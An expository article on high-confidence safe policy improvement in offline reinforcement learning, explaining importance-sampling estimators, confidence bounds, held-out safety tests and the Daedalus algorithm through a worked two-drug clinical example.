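# High-Confidence Safe Policy Improvement over a Human Behavior Policy

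## What a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee promises

Safe policy improvement (SPI) methods use records of past decisions to produce a new decision rule, while limiting the chance that it performs worse than the one already in use. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the rewards that follow them. Researchers have proposed them for medicine, advertising and other settings where an organisation already has a workable way of deciding and a bad replacement would cost money or injure people.

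Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), motivates the idea with the example of doctors treating a disease that is sometimes terminal. The doctors already follow some treatment policy, whether or not it is written down, and their records show what each patient received and what happened next. An algorithm could analyse those records and propose a different policy. Thomas considers the new policy safe to deploy if and only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as the current one. What this guarantee promises depends on how "good" and "high confidence" are defined.

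### Policies, trajectories and returns

A state describes the situation just before a decision, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. An action is what the decision-maker does, such as prescribing a drug. Each action is followed by a reward, which is a number measuring how well things went, and a new state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete episode, from first state to last reward.

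The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor below 1 for every step before it. J(π), the expected return of the policy π, is the average return over all the trajectories π could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed log of trajectories and cannot try anything out. The policy that produced the log is the behavior policy, which is also the baseline, π_b, when the aim is to improve on it. The log contains only the outcomes of actions taken. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that for any one patient the learner sees the outcome with treatment or without it, never both. To estimate the return of a different policy, one has to reweight the logged outcomes, usually with importance weights (ratios of the new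 policy's action probabilities to the behavior policy's).

In a small example, clinicians treat one condition with two drugs, A and B. They randomly give A to 80% of patients and B to 20%. Each patient comes once, and the reward is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a trajectory is a single prescription and its result. Treatment succeeds with probability 0.60 on A and 0.70 on B. The baseline return is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62, while a policy that always prescribes B has a return of 0.70. The learner has only the log, not these rates. Because the clinicians choose at random, the two groups of patients are comparable. If they had kept B for healthier patients, its success rate would partly reflect those patients' better health.

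### The formal guarantee

An SPI algorithm takes in the log and returns a policy π such that

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both returns in this formula are true expected returns in the real environment, not estimates from the log. ζ (zeta) is the loss of return the user will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the maximum probability that the guarantee fails. With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 in the drug example, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of returning a policy that succeeds in at least 61% of patients.

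The name "improvement" therefore slightly overstates the guarantee. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call ζ a slack parameter and note that the new policy need not improve on the old one. Other versions are stricter. Sawarni and colleagues would adopt a new policy only when a confidence bound on its advantage over the baseline lies above zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, replace the right-hand side with a fixed number, ρ₋, which the user chooses. In their experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the current policy's return.

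That last choice matters because a success rate estimated from 100 patients has a standard error of about 0.05. A log could easily put the clinicians' success rate at 0.57 when it is really 0.62, and the algorithm would then use a lower baseline than the hospital intended. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) assume that the algorithm is given the baseline policy itself instead of its performance. They think this is more natural because the aim is to improve an existing policy. That is usually true when software made the logged decisions, but the action probabilities of human clinicians are seldom known.

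Every version of the guarantee has two limits. J is an average over episodes, so the inequality constrains only the mean outcome, not how outcomes vary across patients. The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the logged data. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the data were collected. The method would then be too optimistic about that drug, and no choice of δ would correct for this.

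### Two readings of the probability

The symbol Pr needs something random to refer to, and the literature has two candidates.

On the frequentist reading, the true success rates are fixed and the log is random. Another hundred patients would have given a different log, and perhaps a different policy. If the clinicians could repeatedly collect a log and run the algorithm, at most a share δ of the runs would return a policy below the floor. Thomas and colleagues define their guarantee this way. Sawarni and colleagues measured the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline, which they call the mistake rate, by repeatedly generating synthetic datasets. With δ = 0.05, they report a mistake rate at or below 0.05 across more than 2,000 repetitions. A hospital could not run this check, because it has one log and does not know the true returns.

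A 95% lower bound comes from a procedure that, over random draws of the log, produces a bound at or below the policy's true performance at least 95% of the time. Suppose a researcher computes such a bound from a particular log and gets 0.8 for a new policy. Thomas warns against the common mistake of reporting that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. Once the log is fixed, the bound and the true performance are both fixed numbers, so nothing random remains.

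The Bayesian reading does license a sentence like the one Thomas forbids, at the price of a prior. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, updates it on the log, and asks in what share of the resulting posterior distribution the new policy does well enough. Delage and Mannor developed this idea as the percentile criterion. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, it takes the form of a search for a policy π and the largest number y such that

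P_post( J(π) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P_post is the posterior probability over the environment's transition probabilities. According to *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this amounts to maximizing the value at risk of the return, a measure familiar from finance: the level that the return reaches in all but the worst fraction δ of plausible environments. Laroche and colleagues start from a version that compares the new policy with the baseline. Among the policies that satisfy J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, they look for the one with the highest expected return. Solving such problems exactly is computationally hard in general, so practical methods approximate.

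The prior can matter a good deal when data are few. Suppose 14 of 20 patients on B recovered. If an analyst's prior is equivalent to 20 earlier patients, half of whom recovered, the posterior mean for B is 24/40 = 0.60, no better than A. With 1,400 recoveries among 2,000 patients, the same prior gives 0.698, so it has little effect. In general, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the estimate that best fits the log. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) argues for the frequentist version because a good prior is sometimes difficult to construct.

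Laroche and colleagues write that methods based on importance weights give frequentist bounds, while their own method gives Bayesian ones. "Bayesian" describes their starting point better than their result, because the condition they end up with, a minimum number of times that a state and action must occur together in the log, contains no prior. Galesloot and colleagues state the same kind of guarantee for a single true environment. Their inequalities hold for that environment with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, which is a frequentist claim. When a paper in this literature says "with high probability", it helps to check whether the probability is over the data or over possible environments.

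### What "safe" means here

Thomas and colleagues explicitly define safety to mean that "the probability that our algorithm returns a policy with performance below a baseline" is at most δ. The baseline is a threshold on return, and the definition does not mention injury, dangerous states or any outcome that the reward leaves out.

The guarantee is also a property of an algorithm. Thomas and colleagues call policies safe too, but they use the word to describe our belief about a policy given the data, not the policy itself. Thomas calls a policy good if its true return is at or above the threshold, and bad if it is below. A safe algorithm can output a bad policy, but it rarely does.

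Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term" and list several of its uses. It can mean protection against parametric uncertainty, which is ignorance about the environment due to limited data, or against internal uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains even when the environment is perfectly known. It can also refer to whether people can interrupt an agent, or to how an agent explores when a wrong move is dangerous. SPI addresses only parametric uncertainty.

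Thomas also worries that a policy may improve on the old one by the formal measure and still behave in ways nobody wanted, because the measure was wrong. No amount of data would solve this problem. He cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1964 that a goal-seeking machine gives its users what they ask for, not what they should have asked for. In 2015 Thomas knew of no specific remedy in the literature beyond adjusting the reward function by trial and error.

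### Why the algorithm must be free to change nothing

In the two-drug example, if B is actually worse, with a success rate of 0.50 against A's 0.60, a small log can easily hide this. In a log of 100 patients, 80 on A and 20 on B, B will look better than A by chance about 20% of the time. An algorithm that always recommends the better-looking drug would then recommend the wrong one, so it would not satisfy a guarantee with δ = 0.05. With 2,000 patients the same mistake would occur in fewer than one log in a thousand, but an offline learner cannot collect more data.

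Thomas's algorithms can decline to propose a new policy by returning No Solution Found (NSF), in which case the baseline stays in use. Declining never counts as a failure, since the baseline cannot perform worse than itself. The algorithms also need this option because a user may set a floor that no available policy can reach. If the hospital set the floor at 0.75, no mixture of A and B would reach it, so any policy the algorithm returned would be bad, and it would have to return NSF at least 95% of the time to satisfy δ = 0.05.

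A method can fall back on the baseline for only part of the policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, change the baseline only in states where their model of the environment is accurate. Laroche and colleagues copy the baseline's probabilities for actions that are rare in the log. Sawarni and colleagues let a treatment policy abstain for some patients, who then receive whatever the baseline would have given them.

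Because the algorithm may return NSF, the guarantee only ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns either NSF or a good policy. When δ = 0.05, this does not mean that a returned policy is good with 95% confidence. Thomas constructs an algorithm that returns NSF with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. It is safe by the definition, because it returns a policy with probability at most δ, but if no policy can reach the threshold, every policy it returns is bad. If an algorithm finds a solution in only 10% of logs, a 5% failure probability over all logs would allow half of the policies it returns to be worse than the baseline.

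An algorithm that always returns NSF is perfectly safe but useless, so the mistake rate means little alone. Sawarni and colleagues therefore also report an improvement rate, the probability of returning a policy strictly better than the baseline.

Keeping the baseline is safe in the everyday sense only if the baseline was already safe. Galesloot and colleagues raise this point against the method of Laroche and colleagues. They write that it offers "approximate guarantees of improvement over an assumed-to-be-safe policy", without bounding how safe the resulting policy is.

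### When return improves and harm rises

The two drugs also differ in their rates of severe harm, which the reward leaves out. The rate is one in a thousand patients for drug A and one in a hundred for drug B.

| Policy | Return (success rate) | Rate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Clinicians' baseline: 80% A, 20% B | 0.62 | 0.0028 |
| Always B | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Given enough data, an SPI algorithm will replace the clinicians' policy with "always B", and the guarantee will hold. Among 10,000 patients, successes will increase by 800 and severe harms will rise from 28 to 100. The clinicians may have favoured A because they had seen B cause severe harm, but that caution enters the calculation only as a low frequency of B in the log.

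One could subtract a penalty from the reward for each severe harm, but the ranking of the two policies then depends on the size of the penalty. "Always B" still ranks higher if a severe harm weighs as much as ten successes, while the baseline ranks higher if it weighs as much as twelve. The formal guarantee holds under either weight, so it doesn't help choose between them. The alternative is to log harm as its own signal and constrain it separately.

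The central question is whether "no worse than the baseline", which SPI establishes for expected return, can extend to harm. Harm is much harder to learn about from the log than return, because among 1,000 of these clinicians' patients there would be about 620 successes and, on average, fewer than three severe harms.

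## Estimating a new policy's return from logged decisions

To decide whether to output a new policy, an SPI algorithm must estimate the policy's return and account for the estimate's error. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from trajectories that other policies produced. The method builds on importance sampling, a much older statistical technique.

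### The importance-weighted return

Write p_π(τ) for the probability that policy π produces the trajectory τ. It is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

p_π(τ) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

The learner does not know the environment's factors, written P. They are the same under every policy, however, so they cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π_b:

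w(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_πb(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

This ratio is the importance weight. Multiplying it by the trajectory's return R(τ) gives the importance-weighted return, whose expected value under the baseline is

Σ p_πb(τ) · w(τ) · R(τ) = Σ p_πb(τ) · [p_π(τ) / p_πb(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ p_π(τ) · R(τ) = J(π)

The average of the importance-weighted returns in a log is an unbiased estimate of J(π), so its mean over many logs equals the true return. Thomas proves that this holds even when the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The calculation requires the probability that the baseline policy assigned to each logged action.

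In the drug example, patients who received B have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 under the policy "always B", and patients who received A have a weight of 0/0.8 = 0. Out of 100 patients, the clinicians successfully treat 14 with B on average. Each of them counts five times, so the estimate is on average 70/100 = 0.70, the true return of "always B".

### Actions missing from the log

The cancellation works only if the baseline could have produced every trajectory that the new policy can produce. Suppose the clinicians never prescribe a third drug, C, and a new policy gives half of the patients B and the other half C. B patients now have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the expected estimate is 0.14 × 2.5 = 0.35. If C succeeds in 80% of patients, the true return is 0.75, but the estimate in effect counts every C patient as a failure.

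Thomas proves that, with non-negative returns, such a gap can only make the expected estimate too low. A lower bound built on the estimate therefore stays valid, although it may be too low to be useful. With negative returns, the missing part could be negative, which would make the estimate too high, so Thomas and colleagues first rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1.

Actions that are rare in the log cause a milder version of the same problem, because their weights are very large. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, cap the weights by never dividing by less than a chosen minimum probability. If that minimum were 0.25, the weight for B would fall from 5 to 4 and the expected estimate for "always B" from 0.70 to 0.56. As long as the action probabilities are right, capping never raises the expected estimate above the true return, but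 it makes rarely logged actions look worse than they are.

### Three lower bounds

With 100 patients, the estimate for "always B" has a standard error of 0.17, so an estimate of 0.70 proves very little. The usual remedy is to subtract a margin that shrinks as the log grows. A standard margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest value a single term could take.

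For importance-weighted returns, b can be extremely large. Thomas illustrates this with a gridworld, a small simulated maze with four possible moves and up to 100 steps. From 500,000 trajectories of a policy that moved at random, importance sampling estimated the return of a better policy as 0.900, which was correct to three decimal places. The largest importance-weighted return in the log was 68, but the largest possible one was about 10⁶⁰. With b that large, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of about −10⁵⁷.

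The concentration inequality that Thomas and colleagues use avoids the problem by truncation. Let Xᵢ be the importance-weighted return of trajectory i, and let Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) for some cut-off c. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) s² / n)

where Ȳ is the average of the Yᵢ and s² is their sample variance. Truncation can only lower the terms, so any lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on J(π). The largest possible value no longer appears, and c takes its place. A small c discards much of the return of heavily weighted trajectories and lowers Ȳ, while a large c increases the margin. Thomas and colleagues choose c on one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, since a cut-off chosen on the same data would invalidate the inequality.

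The second bound uses Student's t-test and subtracts t·s/√n from the sample mean, where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. It assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, which is not exactly true but is a close approximation when the log is large.

The third is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa. It resamples the original log with replacement to create 2,000 new logs and computes the mean of each. When δ = 0.05, the lower bound is roughly the 5th percentile of these means, adjusted for bias and skewness. BCa assumes that the resampled means vary as much as the means of fresh logs would.

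Only the concentration inequality adds no false assumption, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it safe and those that use the t-test or BCa semi-safe. They defend the approximations by arguing that, in real applications, the assumption of normality may be closer to the truth than the assumption that the environment never changes. They also note that medical researchers routinely use BCa.

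Thomas and his coauthors tested the bounds on samples from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail and a mean of 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often each bound exceeded the mean over 100,000 trials. The bound from the concentration inequality never did. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5%. When Thomas repeated the test in his dissertation with a million trials, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

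The gamma test is fairly easy because that distribution has a skewness of about 1.4, compared with 2.1 for the importance-weighted returns of "always B" in the drug example, where there is only one decision per patient. An error rate of zero also suggests that the bound is lower than it needs to be, since it is allowed to fail 5% of the time.

### How many patients "always B" needs

Suppose the hospital knows that its clinicians' success rate is 0.62 and wants 95% confidence that "always B" has a return at least that high. The importance-weighted return is 5 with probability 0.14 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 25 × 0.14 − 0.70² = 3.01, so its standard deviation is about 1.74.

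If the estimate is exactly 0.70, a normal approximation gives the lower bound 0.70 − 1.645 × 1.74/√n, which reaches 0.62 at about 1,270 test patients. Hoeffding's inequality, with b = 5, needs about 5,850 patients to reach the same bound. The truncated inequality needs about 4,480, plus those used to choose c. The best cut-off here is c = 5, which truncates nothing, because every term is either 0 or 5 and a lower c shrinks the whole bound in proportion.

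These figures assume that the estimate equals its expected value. With 1,270 patients, the estimate falls below 0.70 about half of the time, and the test then fails even though "always B" is better. The normal bound needs about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of passing.

### When patients return

Now suppose each patient makes five visits instead of one, the clinicians choose the drug afresh at every visit, and the return is the share of visits at which treatment succeeds. The baseline still has a return of 0.62 and "always B" a return of 0.70, but each weight is now a product of five ratios. The weight is 5⁵ = 3,125 for the roughly one in 3,125 patients who received B every time, and zero for everyone else. The standard deviation rises from 1.74 to about 41, and the normal bound needs around 700,000 patients. The skewness is about 60, so the gamma test gives little information about this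 case.

A refinement called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to the visit where it occurs, since later choices cannot affect earlier rewards. It stays unbiased and reduces the number of patients needed to about 62,000, which is still about 50 times as many as for a single visit.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the variance of an importance sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the horizon H, the number of decisions in an episode. In its example, the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, the new policy always takes the first, and the only reward is 1 for taking the first action at all H steps. A logged trajectory earns this reward with probability 1/2ᴴ and then has a weight of 2ᴴ. With n trajectories, the variance of the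 estimate is therefore (2ᴴ − 1)/n. At 20 steps, the new policy's true return is 1, but an estimate from 100,000 trajectories, though unbiased, has a 91% chance of being 0.

Thomas saw a similar problem in his gridworld. A near-optimal policy produced one trajectory in about half of its episodes, but the logging policy had only about a 10⁻⁴⁷ chance of generating it. That trajectory contributed more than half of the estimate's expected value. Because it never appeared in the log, the estimate stayed far below the true return of 0.97.

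Exponential growth in variance is a worst case. Where the new policy and the baseline choose with the same probabilities, the ratio is 1 and adds no variance. Guo and colleagues apply this to options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps, such as driving a taxi to a pick-up point. If a new policy changes only one three-step option that occurs once per episode, the effective horizon is three, however long the episode. A hospital therefore needs far less data to evaluate a change to one decision in a long course of treatment than a change to every decision.

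They also show when earlier weights can be dropped. Split the weight into an earlier part W₁, with mean 1, and a later part W₂. Then, for any reward r,

E[W₁W₂r] = E[W₂r] + Cov(W₁, W₂r)

so leaving out W₁ causes a bias equal to the covariance. Their algorithm estimates this bias from the log and keeps only as many recent weights as give the lowest estimated error. If the five visits in the drug example really are independent, the covariance is zero, each visit needs only its own weight, and about 255 patients are enough. If instead a drug given at one visit affects the next, the estimate is biased, and a confidence bound that ignores the bias may fail more often than δ allows.

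### Weighted and doubly robust estimators

Part of the variance comes from chance in how many patients received the relevant drug. Suppose that 26 of 100 patients happened to get B and that 18 of them recovered. Ordinary importance sampling gives 5 × 18/100 = 0.90, simply because B was over-represented. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĵ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

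Here it gives 18/26 = 0.69. When returns are between 0 and 1, the estimate always is too. For "always B", the effective standard deviation falls to about 1.02.

Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, and the estimate is the return that the baseline got. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same pattern for a related estimator, whose expected value starts at the baseline's return and moves toward the new policy's as trajectories accumulate. This bias is awkward for a safety test because it makes a policy that is worse than the baseline look better than it is. Thomas therefore treats bounds from weighted estimators as approximate, and warns that they may in effect be bounds on the performance of the best behavior policy.

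Weighting also removes the protection against missing actions. For the policy that gives half of the patients B and half C, weighted importance sampling converges to 0.70, the success rate on B, even if C cures nobody. Weighting doesn't solve the horizon problem either. In Guo and colleagues' construction, the weighted estimate is 0 until the first successful trajectory appears and 1 afterward, so it still takes exponentially many trajectories to become reliable.

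Another way to reduce variance is to predict outcomes with a model. An analyst could fit a model of the environment to the log and compute the new policy's return inside it, without any weights. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such estimates have a bias that is hard to quantify from data, which makes them less credible. Their doubly robust estimator uses the model's predictions and then corrects them with weighted data. For a single decision it is

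V̂(s) + w · (r − R̂(s, a))

where R̂ is the model's prediction of the reward and V̂ is the average prediction under the new policy. For longer episodes they apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the last.

If a model predicts that B succeeds in 65% of patients, each patient given A contributes 0.65, each success on B contributes 0.65 + 5 × 0.35 = 2.40, and each failure on B contributes 0.65 − 5 × 0.65 = −2.60. The mean is 0.70, which is correct even though the model's prediction is wrong, and the standard deviation falls to 1.03. A poor model that predicts 40% also leaves the estimate unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1.19.

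The analyst has to fit the model on separate data and still needs the right action probabilities. An accurate model can compensate for wrong probabilities, hence the name "doubly robust". Even with a perfect model, the estimate varies because outcomes and transitions between states are random, and Jiang and Li note that this variation can be large.

The table gives the number of test patients needed for the lower bound for "always B" to reach 0.62, again assuming that the estimate is exactly 0.70. The doubly robust rows use the model that predicts 65%.

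| Estimator | Lower bound | Standard deviation | Patients | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Hoeffding | 1.74 | 5,850 | exact |
| Importance sampling | Truncated inequality | 1.74 | 4,480 | exact |
| Importance sampling | Normal | 1.74 | 1,270 | approximate |
| Doubly robust | Hoeffding | 1.03 | 5,850 | exact |
| Doubly robust | Normal | 1.03 | 450 | approximate |
| Weighted importance sampling | Normal | 1.02 | 440 | approximate |

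The doubly robust estimator doesn't give a narrower confidence interval under Hoeffding's inequality, because its terms still span a range of 5, from −2.60 to 2.40. Jiang and Li find strict confidence intervals usually too pessimistic in practice and use normal approximations in their experiments.

Thomas and Brunskill combine the two ideas in a weighted doubly robust estimator, then blend it with a purely model-based estimate in proportions chosen to minimise error. In their simulations, the blend often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. However, they accept some bias to make a single estimate as accurate as possible, so their result does not provide a lower bound.

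### Confidence bounds in 2025 and 2026

Better estimators have little left to gain in an example this simple. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the efficiency bound for a single decision, which is the lowest large-sample variance available without assuming a correct parametric model:

E[w² · Var(R | S, A)] + Var(q(S, π))

where q(S, π) is the new policy's expected reward in state S. With only one type of patient the second term is zero and the first is 0.2 × 25 × 0.21 = 1.05, which corresponds to about 440 patients under a normal bound. The weighted estimator already reaches this floor. The gap between 440 and several thousand patients therefore comes from the exact bounds.

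That gap remained in 2025. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality for its main results because the guarantee then holds exactly, but notes that the bounds are often conservative. It offers the bootstrap as a tighter alternative, whose guarantee holds only as the log grows without limit.

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) tries to narrow the gap for problems with one decision per episode. It uses a betting argument, which rules out a candidate value for the return if a gambler betting against that value would have grown rich on the logged data. The width of the resulting bounds depends on the variance of the weighted rewards, and the guarantee holds for logs of any size. The same method yields an upper bound, since the weighted failures w(1 − r) have expected value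 1 − J(π). The economics survey describes another approach, which replaces the sharp cut-off at c with a logarithmic smoothing of the weights.

For long episodes, how precise an estimate can be depends on what the analyst is willing to assume. Jiang and Li point out that building more structure into the problem reduces the theoretical lower bound on variance, but that every added assumption makes the estimate less credible. The economics survey cites a result by Kallus and Uehara in which this bound grows only polynomially with the horizon. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that intervals valid for finite logs exist under mild regularity conditions. It also notes that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, because evaluation requires data only along the paths that policy would take.

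The 2025 survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* divides confidence intervals into model-based, direct (which estimate the value function without a full model), importance sampling and doubly robust. *PERRY* (2025) adds two ways to build intervals from real and synthetic data together, which could help when logs are small.

All the calculations for "always B" assumed that the hospital chose this policy before looking at the test patients. An algorithm that searches the log for a promising policy and then evaluates it on the same patients will tend to pick one that happened to do well on them, so the stated confidence no longer holds. *SNPL* (2025) constructs lower bounds that cover several outcomes at once and remain valid after such a search, provided that the selection is stable. Its finite-sample version combines importance weights with an inequality from the same family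 as the truncated one and splits δ among the policies and outcomes. Thomas and colleagues chose the simpler solution of keeping the test patients out of the search.

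## High-confidence policy improvement by a held-out safety test

The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues takes the log, the floor ρ₋ and the failure probability δ, and returns either one new policy or NSF. It first divides the log so that the search doesn't use the test patients.

### Two candidates and one log

Suppose the hospital tests two candidate policies on all of its patients, and both are slightly worse than the clinicians' baseline. Each policy's 95% lower bound wrongly clears the floor in up to 5% of logs. If the hospital adopts any candidate that passes, it adopts a bad policy whenever either bound is wrong, which happens in up to 10% of logs, or 2δ. The rate reaches 10% if the two bounds never fail on the same log, and 9.75% if they fail independently. With twenty such candidates and independent failures, it reaches 64%.

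Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, but a continuous family of policies has infinitely many. Thomas and colleagues instead put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set. The algorithm uses the search set to choose a single candidate, then computes a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set. If the bound is at or above ρ₋, it outputs the candidate, and otherwise it outputs NSF. Because the algorithm tests only one policy, the chance that it outputs a bad one is at most δ, however many policies the search considered. This guarantee is exact with the truncated concentration inequality and approximate with the t-test or the bootstrap.

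### Choosing a candidate that will pass

Any offline learning method could supply the candidate, but a policy with a high estimated return may have such variable weights that it has little chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues therefore search for the policy with the highest value of

- Ĵ(π), if the predicted lower bound on J(π) is at least ρ₋
- the predicted lower bound itself, otherwise

Ĵ(π) is the weighted importance sampling estimate from the search set. Its bias cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the held-out test determines what the algorithm returns. The predicted bound combines the mean and spread of the search data with the size of the test set.

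With a log of 2,000 patients, the hospital uses 400 to search for a policy and 1,600 to test it. If the search data give "always B" a return of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 1.74, the predicted normal bound is 0.70 − 1.645 × 1.74/√1600 = 0.628, which is above the clinicians' 0.62. If the hospital used the search sample size of 400 in the formula, the bound would be 0.557, and it would wrongly predict that "always B" would fail. Even with a predicted pass, the test succeeds only about 58% of the time if the true return is 0.70.

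If the test fails, the hospital cannot simply divide the log differently and try again, because that would be a second test on largely the same patients, and the error rate could again rise to 2δ.

### Mixing the candidate with the initial policy

When the search set is small, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that did extremely well on those few trajectories and that then fails the test. The result is safe but wastes the log. Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate can move by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

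μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|s)

If α = 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture can take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out the best policies.

The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search set into up to 20 parts, optimises π for a given α on all parts but one, and scores the resulting mixture on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, it averages the scores, picks the α with the highest average, and optimises π again on the whole search set.

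Mixing also changes how much data the test needs, and the effect depends on the number of decisions. When patients come once, α = 0.5 means giving B to 60% of them, for a return of 0.66. The weights vary less, but the gain is also half as large, so the normal bound reaches 0.62 at about 1,600 test patients, compared with 1,270 for "always B". With five visits, the weights multiply, so a small change at each visit takes far less data to evaluate than a large one. At α = 0.25, patients receive B at 40% of visits and the return is 0.64, a quarter of the full improvement. The bound then reaches 0.62 at about 7,250 patients, roughly 1% of the some 700,000 needed for "always B".

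### Daedalus and its erratum

Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental version for users who can deploy each approved policy and collect more data. They call it Daedalus, after the mythological father who urged Icarus to be cautious. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial one. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the approved policy with the highest predicted return for a fixed number of trajectories.
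2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set.
3. Choose a candidate from the search set and test it.
4. If it passes, and its predicted return is higher than that of every approved policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Emptying the test set matters because its trajectories have influenced which policy runs next, and therefore which data the next search will use. Testing a later candidate on the same trajectories would be like using one experiment both to form a hypothesis and to confirm it.

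A variant, Daedalus2, has this problem, but each of its tests uses more trajectories than the last because it never empties the test set. As a result, the importance-weighted returns are not guaranteed to be unbiased. Thomas and colleagues expect this bias to be small compared with the caution of the strict bound, but their theoretical analysis covers only Daedalus. With the strict bound, Daedalus2 is provably safe until it first changes its policy.

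Even for Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most min{1, 2δ}, a figure that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to

min{1, kδ}

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% after ten rounds, not 10%. After twenty rounds it reaches 100% and provides no guarantee. The correct form had already appeared in his dissertation.

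The true probability may be lower, since kδ is the sum of the error rates and doesn't account for their overlap. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% after ten rounds. Thomas left open whether this bound holds, because the rounds share a search set. A user who wants an overall error rate of 5% over ten rounds can set δ = 0.005 for each, but the normal bound then needs about 2.5 times as many test patients.

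### What the 2015 experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 4 × 4 gridworld, Mountain Car (a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill), and a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. They set δ to 0.05 in each case.

On Mountain Car, the strict bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it produced improvements with 900. With a cross-validated mixture, 400 were enough. The bootstrap needed the least data, and its incremental version improved the policy with as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000, the one-shot algorithm found an optimal policy under all three bounds.

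Collecting data in rounds also helped. With 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, the one-shot algorithm reached a mean normalised return of about 0.6 on Mountain Car, compared with 0.7 to 0.86 for Daedalus2. As Daedalus2 adopts better policies, the new trajectories resemble those that still better policies would produce, so the weights vary less.

The researchers also counted how often Daedalus2 wrongly approved a policy. They found no errors in the gridworld or the advertising task, and an error rate below 0.6% on Mountain Car, against the 5% allowed. Reusing test data therefore did little harm in these problems. The advertising result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version of the algorithm ran only ten times. Even with a true error rate of 5% per run, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten runs.

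Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, use the same scheme to train a planner for automated vehicles. The planner replaces its driving policy only when a bootstrap lower bound on the new policy's return exceeds the estimated return of the current one, and a rule-based policy takes over whenever the learned one is worse. They describe the result as monotonic improvement, but each update has its own chance of error.

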